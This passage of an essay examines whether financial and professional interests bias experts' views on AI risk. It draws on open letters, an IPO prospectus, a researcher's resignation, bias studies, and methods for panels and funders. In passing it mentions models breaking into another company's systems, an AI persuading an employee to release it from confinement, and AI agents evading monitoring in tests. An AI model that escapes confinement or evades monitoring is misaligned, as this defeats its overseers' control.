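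One participant thought both sides were well paid for believing that AI matters enormously. The participant also thought nobody could earn as much by having strong opinions about malaria. If so, money could help explain why both sides think AI is so important, but not why one expects it to go well and the other expects it to kill everyone.

What people said before they had an interest, or at some risk to it, is better evidence of whether it shaped their views than their salaries are. A Mechanize co-founder pointed out that he had been publicly arguing against AI risk since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. Yudkowsky wrote that he had sharply changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main backer, who was paying for an attempt to build advanced AI, that the AI might first have to be made safe. In the early 2020s he announced that technical safety research, which had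 been much of MIRI's work, would not be finished in time. He had also received a gift of cryptocurrency meant partly to leave him free to change his mind.

These histories are evidence against the idea that either man adopted his opinion for the salary. They don't rule out motivated cognition, because people will make substantial sacrifices to keep a consistent story about themselves, as another participant observed.

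The general objection to explaining an opinion by a motive is that the explanation is too easy to reverse. A motive explains an opinion only if the opposite opinion would have counted against the explanation. Critics of the AI experts in the forecasting tournament could also have found a motive had the experts' estimates been low. They could also give the same explanation for the opinions of experts on nuclear war or climate change.

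An expert's testimony is still useful when the reader doesn't know which way the expert's interest biases it, though it is harder to weigh. Suppose a reader gives a 10 percent chance that AI is very dangerous, and then an expert says that it is. If the expert gains by raising the alarm, the insider's figures from the table apply and the reader should move to 14 percent. If the expert gains by reassuring people, the figures are reversed. The expert would then raise the alarm with probability 0.4 if AI is dangerous and 0.1 if it isn't, so the reader should move to 31 percent. A reader who thinks the two cases equally likely should average the probabilities, giving 0.65 and 0.35, and move to 17 percent. The result is closer to 14 than to 31 because experts who gain by raising the alarm do so more often.

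### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is one that would lose the speaker money, standing or comfort if people believed it. American courts admit some of these statements despite the rule against hearsay, on the theory that people rarely say such things unless they believe them. The theory gives more reason to think the speaker is sincere than to think the statement is true, since people have given up a great deal for beliefs that were wrong.

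In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with 1,171 signatures in one version. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that progress.

On its face, the letter's request could cost its signers money, because many employees of AI companies own shares that would probably lose value in a slowdown. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* quotes a comment by Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI employee who signed, saying that companies' default interest is to "push the accelerator all the way down."

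But signing a call for a slowdown costs an employee much less than the slowdown itself would. If a slowdown would cut the value of her shares by $1 million, and her signature makes it more likely by one chance in 100,000, her expected loss from signing is $10. The Mechanize co-founder made the same point about billionaires who call for higher taxes, since one billionaire's advocacy is very unlikely to change their own tax bill.

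The professional risk of signing also depended on the employer. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google, including DeepMind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, so his staff risked little by joining him and may even have gained some standing. Anthropic may also have hired more people who were already worried. Signing was probably riskier at Meta, which declined to comment on the letter (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), although its chief AI scientist also signed.

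Everyone signed the same letter a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, so the signatures are not a thousand independent warnings. Not everyone who signed favored slowing down. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want governments to prepare for very fast progress, but much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

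### When companies ask for restraint

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said only that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future," which committed it to very little. Anthropic's endorsement added little to the signatures, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several other founders had already signed. In September Amodei went further in an essay, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the pace of development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

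The companies might gain from a slowdown and from compulsory audits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slows down together, the leader stays in front. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, adds that large companies can absorb the cost of compulsory audits more easily than startups can. An audit that cost $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but all the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

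The endorsers had given up little by mid-September. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that no company supporting Amodei's proposal had named a forthcoming model that it would delay. Anthropic had made some smaller sacrifices, such as pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks. Holding back a finished model that customers were waiting for would be far better evidence of sincerity than praising restraint.

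Sacks challenged the two companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning an attempt to bend regulation to their own advantage. But in the same message he said that slowing down would be "simply good business," because customers want reliable products and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to lawsuits. He could therefore attribute either choice to self-interest. The employees had also written in July that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone, so even a sincere company might refuse.

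Anthropic's share prospectus, which it published in October, allows a better comparison because the company was addressing investors instead of politicians. It told them that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." A finance professor told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling list of risks. Disclosure also helps protect a company if shareholders sue later, so the warning may be less contrary to Anthropic's interest than it seems.

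In Anthropic's prospectus, the emphasis given to extinction risk is more revealing than the warning itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi found that the company mentioned extinction only briefly, played down the danger and said it would not slow frontier AI development on its own. If Anthropic talked about extinction mainly to make its products look powerful, we would expect it to do so most when selling shares. The prospectus is therefore some evidence against the popular view that warnings about AI are marketing. It is also a reason to doubt how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Neither inference is very strong, because lawyers shape such documents and thezvi is worried about extinction.

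### The researcher who left before his shares vested

Jacob Coxon spent about three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep). Coxon told her that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation.

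He didn't say what the shares were worth, but Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public that November, so even a modest grant could have been valuable. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he said the money had barely affected his decision. That makes the sacrifice weaker evidence, because giving something up proves less if a person doesn't much want it.

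In November a Stanford professor asked Coxon why he was still keeping his OpenAI shares, and Coxon replied, "I like money, bro" (NDTV, *I Like Money, Bro*). The answer embarrassed him, but it makes leaving the Anthropic shares behind more impressive. A few days later he promised to give the full value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organizations (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026).

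Until that promise, his remaining stake could have biased him either way, because his OpenAI shares would probably lose value if his warning led to strict regulation but might gain if it mainly damaged Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. He also gained attention from his post, which had more than 115 million views within about a day. Almost nobody had heard of him before, and he could now expect a career in public advocacy. He may not have foreseen this, and said the response surprised him.

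Some critics thought Coxon was part of a plot to win regulation that favours the largest companies. According to a Townhall column, the first accounts to spread his post belonged to groups funded through an Anthropic investor's giving, and he once held a scholarship from another investor's foundation. Even if these claims are accurate, they don't show that anyone planned his resignation, because safety groups would have spread a warning from an AI researcher either way. Coxon told Hindustan Times for *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that he made the decision alone and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, which would also explain why they spread the post so quickly. Anyone who believes the theory also has to explain why Anthropic's allies would arrange for someone to accuse it of recklessness shortly before it sold shares. Boston 25 News' *Risks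 spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company named public backlash in its prospectus as a threat to its business.

Coxon's most useful testimony was about his colleagues, who he said "earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked with them, so he was much better placed to know what they believed than to know the chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent unless governments or companies acted. Hubinger kept his job, which exists partly because of alarm about AI, so his figure is not clearly against his interest. But *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet. That part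 of his statement is more credible because it reflects badly on his employer and perhaps on his own team.

Coxon also said things that weakened his own case. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and he told the Stanford audience he wasn't sure he had been right to leave. Someone inventing a scandal would have little reason to say either.

He also disagreed with the belief that Matthews had attributed to computer science majors. By November he thought there was no longer enough time for safety research, which he would have liked to do, and that only political action would slow the companies down. As a researcher with no political career, he was arguing against the value of his own skills. That may become less true, because he was by then much better known for his politics than for his research.

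## Checks researchers can run on their own arguments

Readers had to guess Coxon's motives from what he gave up and what he kept. A researcher can ask herself directly whether she is being fair, but this is a weak check because people who ask themselves that usually answer yes.

### Why introspection is a poor check

The bias blind spot is the tendency to notice bias in other people more than in oneself. JBHE's *Almost Everyone Believes They Are Less Biased Than Their Peers* (2015) reports a survey in which only one of 661 people said they were more biased than the average person.

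Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, calling them "tendencies" to avoid sounding insulting. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students may well reason better than the average American, so the next year's class compared themselves with their classmates. They still rated themselves less susceptible, but by a smaller margin (5.05 against 5.85).

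The students rated themselves as no less prone than their classmates to procrastination or fear of public speaking. Pronin and colleagues think people admit to faults they can notice in themselves. A student knows when she is putting off an essay, but favouring a conclusion feels just like seeing that it is right. Vanity probably contributes too, because the biases people denied tended to be more embarrassing than the faults they admitted.

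Telling people about a bias they have just shown doesn't help much either. When 91 students compared themselves with other students on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, 79 rated themselves better than average. After reading that most people overrate themselves in this way, only 19 of the 79 conceded that they would score lower on an objective measure. Some of the other 60 were surely right, but if the group was typical of the university, only about 45 of the 91 could have been better than average.

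In the last experiment, pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the good score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. Students in those pairs rated the scores' influence on these opinions at 4.30 out of 7 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves. The difference came mainly from the students who had done well, and it was too small to be reliable when the question used the word "self-protective" for the bias. Still, these students could recognize a bias in someone else minutes after showing it themselves.

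*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) explains that people look inside themselves for signs of bias, but bias mostly operates outside awareness, so introspection is a poor way to detect it.

West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found that neither cognitive ability nor thinking habits reduced people's tendency to see themselves as less biased than others. If anything, this blind spot was larger in people with higher ability. The New Yorker reported this as evidence that clever people are more biased in general, which a LessWrong post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, corrected by pointing out that most biases are weaker in people with higher ability. A clever person who claims to be less biased than average may therefore be partly right. But West and colleagues also found that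 people without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves, so researchers need to do more than reflect on their own bias.

### Considering the opposite

Suppose the computer scientist who favours formal verification now believes that proofs about software are the main route to safe AI. She argues that advanced AI will be software, that software does harm when it contains errors, and that proofs can rule out errors that testing would miss.

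A verification researcher can consider the opposite by assuming that her conclusion is false and explaining how that could be. She might imagine that it is 2045, that AI has caused a disaster, and that verification did nothing to prevent it. In the version of this technique used in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, people write at least three arguments for the opposite view. Three is a sensible minimum because the first objection she thinks of is often one she has already answered.

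She writes that a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody had managed to specify "do not harm people" mathematically. The dangerous behaviour also came from a trained network far too large for her tools. The software that confined the AI worked exactly as proved, but the AI persuaded an employee to let it out.

These are serious objections to calling verification the main route, but they are weaker against a narrower claim. A program that controls which files an AI system can open has a job that can be specified precisely, and a proof that it does that job would be worth having.

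*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) provides the classic evidence for the technique. Its two experiments examined how people judge new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were told to consider the opposite, and others received materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Both approaches reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This is what one would expect if people already think they are being fair, since an instruction to be fair would then give them nothing new to do.

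Later results are more mixed. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found in 2000 that experts who listed arguments against a number they had been given were less influenced by it when they made their own estimates. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high score for a supplier put their likelihood of using it again at 68 percent if they considered the opposite, compared with 74 percent otherwise. That difference is statistically significant only on a test that looks for a change in one direction, and their ratings of the supplier's service barely changed.

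A recent experiment with police is closer to a researcher's situation, because its participants had a theory to defend. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) gave 293 current and future German police officers the file of a real murder case in which a Dutch court had convicted an innocent man. The officers gave a first opinion and then read new evidence that the man could hardly have reached the scene in time. Some had to list how this evidence supported their first opinion, and others had to list how the evidence contradicted it. The officers who looked for contradictions proposed more next steps that could prove them wrong, but they rated the man's guilt no differently.

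There may have been little bias to remove, which makes that result less discouraging. In a pilot study, readers of the original file rated the man's guilt at 51 out of 100 and an unknown person's at 41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lenz and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which telling people to try to refute their own theory reduced bias, while asking them for alternative theories did not. On that evidence, the verification researcher should ask why verification would fail, and not just list other fields that might help.

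Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, suggest that the technique may work partly by making people less certain. That would help someone who is overconfident, but it would also lower the confidence of someone who was right. A researcher who has always doubted that her field matters to AI risk should imagine the opposite too, a future in which it turned out to be vital.

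### Swapping the field

One of Wiblin's commenters complained that researchers who call their own fields vital all sound the same to outsiders. A researcher can check whether this applies to her by replacing her field's name in her argument with another discipline's and seeing whether the argument still seems to hold.

The verification researcher might end up with this argument: "Organizations will build advanced AI. Organizations do harm when their incentives are bad, and psychologists can find bad incentives that managers would miss. Organizational psychology is therefore the main route to safe AI." She would probably object at once that bad incentives are only one cause of harm, and that finding them doesn't fix them. But her first objection also applies to her own argument, since software errors are only one cause of harm, and she had called verification the main route without comparing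 it with anything else.

A proof covers every case that the specification describes, including cases nobody thought to test. Organizational psychology has nothing comparable, so this part of her argument doesn't transfer. Swapping the field therefore separates the claims that are specific to verification from those anyone could make about a subject they liked.

The evidence for this check is indirect. Students in Pronin's last experiment saw a bias in their partner that they were slower to see in themselves, which suggests that people judge an argument more strictly when it is somebody else's. But the verification researcher knows that she wrote both versions, and may not be able to read the second as a stranger would. An experimenter could easily test the check by giving verification researchers either the original argument or the rewritten one, at random, and counting the flaws they find.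 If closeness makes them more lenient toward the original, they should find more flaws in the rewritten one. The experimenter would also have to check with outsiders that the two versions are equally good.

Substituting another field into the argument can also mislead if the field is badly chosen. If a verification researcher substitutes astrology, the argument fails because astrology doesn't work, and she learns nothing about verification. If she substitutes computer security, the argument may hold up well because both fields are useful. That would give her a reason to stop calling verification the main route, though not to give up on it.

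### Naming a losing result in advance

Before a researcher sees her results, she should write down which result would show that her field does not matter to AI risk. If she waits, knowing the results is likely to affect her judgment of what they mean. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment about medical decisions, found that how a decision turned out affected how good participants thought it was, even when they agreed that the outcome shouldn't count.

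Committing to a standard early seems to help in other settings. Axt and To describe a hiring experiment in which gender bias disappeared when people committed to their criteria in advance. Some journals accept a study based on its methods, before anyone has seen the results. UnHerd (2020) reported that these studies were only about half as likely as ordinary ones to confirm their hypothesis. Researchers becoming more honest with themselves can't explain the whole difference, because ordinary journals reject many studies that don't confirm their hypothesis, and researchers may choose the new format for hypotheses they already doubt.

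The verification researcher's first attempt, "I would change my mind if verification turned out not to help," commits her to nothing. In her second, more useful attempt, she says she will ask engineers outside her field how many of the next 20 documented serious failures of AI systems a feasible proof would have prevented. If the answer is three or fewer, she will stop calling verification the main route.

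She can work out beforehand whether this is a good test. Suppose that being the main route means preventing at least half of such failures. If the true share is exactly half, and the failures are independent, the chance of three or fewer out of 20 is about 0.1 percent. If the true share is only a tenth, the chance is about 87 percent. Three or fewer would therefore be strong evidence against her claim, and she would be very unlikely to abandon a true claim through bad luck.

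To write the test down, she also has to define "main." To test the narrower claim, she could instead prove that a program confines an AI system, pay a security team to try to break out, and count how many of their successful methods the proof should have ruled out. If most of the successes exploit something she had assumed away, such as faulty hardware or a careless employee, the proof may be correct but of little use.

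A researcher can test her claim against the failures of today's AI systems, but these may not resemble a future catastrophe. If the results are bad for her claim, she can always dismiss them for that reason, and she might be right. Her objection would be more convincing if she had raised it before she saw the results, and had named some other result that would count as evidence. Researchers who can only test their claim by waiting for a disaster should at least admit that nothing they expect to see in the next ten years could change their minds.

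### Suspicious convergence

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis imagines a man called Oliver who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. His friend Eleanor says she is mainly interested in human welfare. Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too.

Lewis gives two reasons to be surprised when the same option is best for two different goals. First, pushing an option to the extreme for one goal often makes it worse for the other, which is why elite runners and throwers train differently. Second, even without such a trade-off, many other options will be nearly as good for the first goal, and one of them will probably be better for the second. For example, very clever people tend to be richer than average, but the cleverest people are not the richest.

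The size of the surprise depends on how many options there are. Suppose each research field has one score for how much the verification researcher enjoys it and another for how much it would reduce AI risk. Both sets of scores follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. If there are only two fields, the one she enjoys more is also the more useful one two times out of three. If there are a hundred, her favourite is also the most useful only about 11 percent of the time. That is much better than picking a field at random, which would succeed 1 percent of the time, but her favourite is still probably not the best. (Lewis notes that the odds improve if a few options are far better than all the rest.)

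Lewis also suggests ways to tell whether a convergence is due to bias. One is to check whether people act differently after changing their minds. People who become convinced that the far future matters enormously should often change their career or their donations. If they just find new reasons for what they were already doing, their reasoning has probably gone wrong. Another is to compare people who encountered the ideas in different orders. If people who knew the opera first are much more likely to think it best for human welfare than people who thought about welfare first, at least one group is biased.

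The verification researcher does fairly well on order, since she concluded that AI risk was serious before she chose a specialty. If she then compared several specialties by what they could do about AI, there is no coincidence to explain. But if she chose verification because she had loved proofs since she was sixteen, and only later decided that it was the main route to safe AI, she is in Oliver's position.

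Her choice of projects is a better test. Lewis points out that the best animal charities for improving the far future should differ from the best ones for helping animals today, yet people tend to recommend the same ones for both. Similarly, if verification matters because of AI, the most useful projects should differ from those that interest people who verify compilers. If she worked on compilers before she became concerned about AI and still does, her concern has changed only how she describes her research.

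The essay's readers soon applied the test to AI safety. Under the LessWrong version, a commenter observed that Yudkowsky had created that site partly to persuade people to fund research on safe AI, and that much of the reasoning there seemed to lead to this conclusion wherever it started. The commenter didn't necessarily disagree with it. In the comments collected under *I think about this post all the time*, another reader proposed that Lewis's examples include the claim that building huge language models is both good for AI's capabilities and the best thing for its safety.

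### When the checks mislead

Researchers often have innocent reasons for concluding that their own field matters. Someone who moved into a field because she thought it mattered will naturally say that it does. The same work can also serve two goals when the problems share a cause. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* gives the example of British policy work that united people worried about the distant future with people worried about present problems, because both groups thought the government planned too little ahead. It suggests that one job may serve both goals for a policy maker, while a programmer may have to choose between them. Its writer admits that the case feels "a bit contrived" and that someone could assemble a similar list of arguments for the other side.

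The verification researcher can also offer a common cause. She likes proofs because they leave no exceptions, and a program that confines a dangerous system shouldn't have any. This explains why something she enjoys might also be useful, but not why it would be more useful than everything else.

People can also look biased because of a role others have given them. The head of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate to effective charities, wrote in a comment on Lewis's essay that she was deeply uncertain which cause was best. Conference organizers had still asked her to make the case for global poverty as a cause on a panel, because people expected that of her. An observer could easily have thought she was biased in the way Oliver was. She added that people who keep making the best case for one view may come to believe it more than they should, so the role can also cause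 real bias.

Scrupulous researchers can overcorrect for bias. Suppose the verification researcher thinks her methods would prevent 20 percent of serious failures, and she halves the figure to 10 in case she is biased. If she had been too hard on her own field from the start, as Boudreau's reviewers may have been with proposals close to their own work, the right figure might be 25 percent, and halving her estimate made it less accurate. She may also lose funding. A foundation that hears 10 percent from her and 40 percent from a rival who made no correction will probably fund the rival, even if the two fields are equally good. She would do better to report 20 percent, disclose her interest, and let the foundation apply the same discount to everyone.

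A skilled reasoner can also pass all four checks without learning anything. She can list three weak objections, swap her field for one nobody respects, name a result that would defeat her argument but could never occur, and think of an elegant reason why her favourite subject is also the best one. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict this, because the completed checks make her case look better to a neutral observer.

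Lewis knew that recognizing the pattern was not enough to avoid it. He wrote that he had made the same kind of suspicious argument for work on global poverty, and was fairly confident that his decision to stay in medicine wasn't really based on the merits either.

Researchers can then compare their claims before and after the checks. The verification researcher first said that proofs are the main route to safe AI. If she did the checks properly, she now tells the foundation that proofs can secure some of the software around an AI system, provided somebody can state exactly what that software must never do. If she still calls proofs the "main route" in her application, a colleague from a rival field should choose the objections, the swap and the losing result for her. The colleague will also have biases, but probably not in favor of verification.

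## Checks for panels and funders that rank risks

A foundation can't count on every applicant to test her own argument, so it may ask a panel of specialists to rank the risks. The panel can still get the order wrong, even if all its members favour their own fields by the same amount.

### Six specialists and three risks

Suppose four AI specialists, one biosecurity specialist and one nuclear specialist rate three risks on a ten-point scale. Without favouritism, all six would give AI 5.5, biological risk 6 and nuclear risk 5. But each adds 2 points to the risk they study.

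| | AI | Biological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four AI specialists | 7.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Biosecurity specialist | 5.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Nuclear specialist | 5.5 | 6 | 7 |
| Average of all six | 6.83 | 6.33 | 5.33 |
| Average without own-field ratings | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |

AI comes first in the plain average, but biological risk comes first if the panel leaves out everyone's rating of their own field. Favouritism raised AI's average by 1.33 points and the other two risks' averages by 0.33 each, because AI researchers held four of the six seats. If each field had held two seats, every average would have risen by 0.67 points and biological risk would still have come first.

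A simple model covers this case and others like it:

rating = rater's general level + merit of the risk + own-field term

A person's rating of a risk has three parts. The general level is how worried the rater is about risks of every kind. The merit is the part the panel wants to know. The own-field term is the amount raters add when they rate the risk they study.

The six specialists are equally pessimistic overall, but real experts differ, as the 2022 forecasting tournament suggested. Suppose the four AI specialists are more pessimistic and add 1 point to every rating. If the panel leaves out own-field ratings, AI still gets 5.5, because only the two less pessimistic members rate it. Biological risk gets 6.8 and nuclear risk 5.8, because the AI specialists rate both. Nuclear risk now ranks above AI only because different members rated the two risks.

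The panel can avoid this by using only the differences between each person's ratings of fields other than their own. The AI specialists put biological risk 1 point above nuclear risk, however gloomy they are. The biosecurity specialist puts AI half a point above nuclear risk, and the nuclear specialist puts biological risk half a point above AI. Together these give the right order, with biological risk first, AI second and nuclear risk third. But AI's position now depends on two people who both compete with AI researchers for money, so a real panel would need more members from outside AI.

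Leaving out own-field ratings also throws away whatever the specialists know. Perhaps the AI specialists have watched systems get around their safeguards and have good reason to be more worried than their colleagues. If all of their 2 extra points come from such knowledge, and the other specialists' extra points are pure favouritism, the correct ratings are 7.5, 6 and 5. The plain average then had the right risk in first place, and the correction introduced the mistake. More generally, AI should come first whenever the AI specialists' extra points contain over half a point more knowledge than the biosecurity specialist's do. The ratings look the same either way, so the panel has to find out from something else. (Li could use later citations for this at the NIH, but a panel on catastrophic risks has nothing similar.)

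A determined specialist can also get around the correction by underrating other risks. If each of the four AI specialists lowers their rating of biological risk by 1 point, its average without own-field ratings falls from 6 to 5.2, and AI ranks first again.

### Disclosure

People with a conflict of interest are usually asked to declare it so that listeners can make allowances. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that this could make advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment, which used 147 students and six jars of coins worth between $10 and $30. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value.

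Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. One group of estimators whose advisers had this conflict of interest learned about it, and another group did not.

| Average, in dollars | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
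| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | 0.82 | 3.32 | 7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when estimators knew about the advisers' conflict of interest. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two possible reasons. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or because they feel that having given fair warning entitles them to. Estimators did seem to discount the advice more once they knew, by about $2.50 on average, but the advice had risen by $4.

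The coin jars were a poor test of how much the conflict itself hurt estimators. People tend to underestimate how much money is in a jar, so inflated advice partly corrected their guesses, and a hidden conflict did them no measurable harm. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and the average guess in the group told about the conflict was almost exactly that, because high and low guesses cancelled out. That group still made the largest errors because its individual guesses were so scattered.

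Cain therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, so an adviser could lose credibility by exaggerating. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000 and those with a disclosed one $255,000.

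When Sah repeated the house-price study in 2019, advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. She found little or no effect on the estimates, but when she combined her data with the original, people who received advice earned less with disclosure than without it.

In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) describe other experiments in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers had a reputation to protect or the people they advised could punish them. They argue that these advisers, unlike those in Cain's experiments, knew the true value so precisely that exaggerating it meant telling an obvious lie. Cain was defending his own research, but the distinction matters for risk panels. An AI specialist who rates AI at 7.5 is probably sincere, and nobody can show that she is lying. Her position is closer to that of the advisers in Cain's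 experiments, who could always claim to believe their own estimates.

Readers may also ignore a disclosure. Carnegie Mellon University's *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* reports a study in which declared conflicts did not change how journal reviewers judged papers.

Disclosure is more useful for interests that the rest of a risk panel can't see, such as shares, a pending grant application or a partner who works at an AI company, than for a specialist's field, which everybody already knows. The panel should also decide in advance what happens when somebody declares an interest. A rule that the person doesn't vote on that risk is easier to apply than an instruction to bear the conflict in mind, which leaves each member to guess how much to discount that person's view.

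### Letting insiders supply the facts

A panel can separate the two jobs that the six specialists were doing at once by having specialists answer factual questions and people from outside the competing fields use the answers to set priorities. For example, the panel might ask an AI specialist how often AI agents have evaded monitoring in tests and what would have to go wrong for this to kill many people, but not whether AI matters more than pandemics. Dividing the work in the same way between natural scientists and economists could test the climate experts' disagreement.

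The evidence for such panels is indirect. Robertson (2011) found that having an unbiased adviser affected laypeople's performance more than anything else, and that laypeople were poor judges of when they needed one. A panel's rules should therefore provide for outsiders before members ask for them.

Outsiders may find it hard to ignore an insider's number. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as what the population of the United States was. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students also read a warning that the suggestions came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Students' answers shifted towards the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference. In a mock trial that Cain also cites, the plaintiff asked some jurors for $15 million to $50 million and others for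 $50 million to $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, although the judge had told jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence.

The outsiders on a risk panel should therefore write down their own ratings before they hear anyone else's, then revise them as they learn the facts. A specialist can mislead a panel by choosing which facts to mention, so the panel also needs more than one specialist from each field, preferably including someone who thinks the field is overrated. Even then, outsiders may undervalue a young field because its ideas are unfamiliar, as Boudreau's reviewers may have done with unusual proposals.

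### Forecasts that someone can score

To test whether specialists' extra points come from knowledge, a panel can also ask everyone for forecasts that it can check within a year or two. It can grade them with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better.

Suppose the panel asks about 20 possible events in AI. The AI specialists give each an 80 percent chance, and the other members give each 40 percent. Each event that happens adds 0.04 to the specialists' score and 0.36 to the others', and each event that doesn't adds 0.64 and 0.16. The lower total wins. The two groups tie if 12 of the events happen, and the specialists win if 13 or more do. The panel has some reason to keep the specialists' ratings of AI if they win clearly, and a reason to leave those ratings out if they lose because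 they keep expecting too much from AI.

Winning would show only that the specialists know about the near future of AI. Short-range forecasts in the 2022 tournament did little to show who was right about 2100.

Dated forecasts can be useful even when nobody can score the last one. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger noted that professional forecasters in the United States have recorded their expectations for inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. He wants a similar record for existential risks, so that people can see how beliefs change. A funder could use one to check whether a field's estimates of its own risk rose just before grant deadlines. Karger also conceded that officials find it hard to act on a bare number from strangers and are more comfortable with analysts who can explain which mechanisms matter, so a panel should ask for reasons as well as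 probabilities.

### An adversarial collaboration about AI

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute organized one in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group were all specialists, whom the organizers found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project, so a funder that has long supported AI safety work helped to choose one side.

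Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the exercise and the median concerned participant spent 31.

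| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

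The two sides barely converged, and part of the small change had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the increased attention politicians and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is an unlikely cause of the disagreement.

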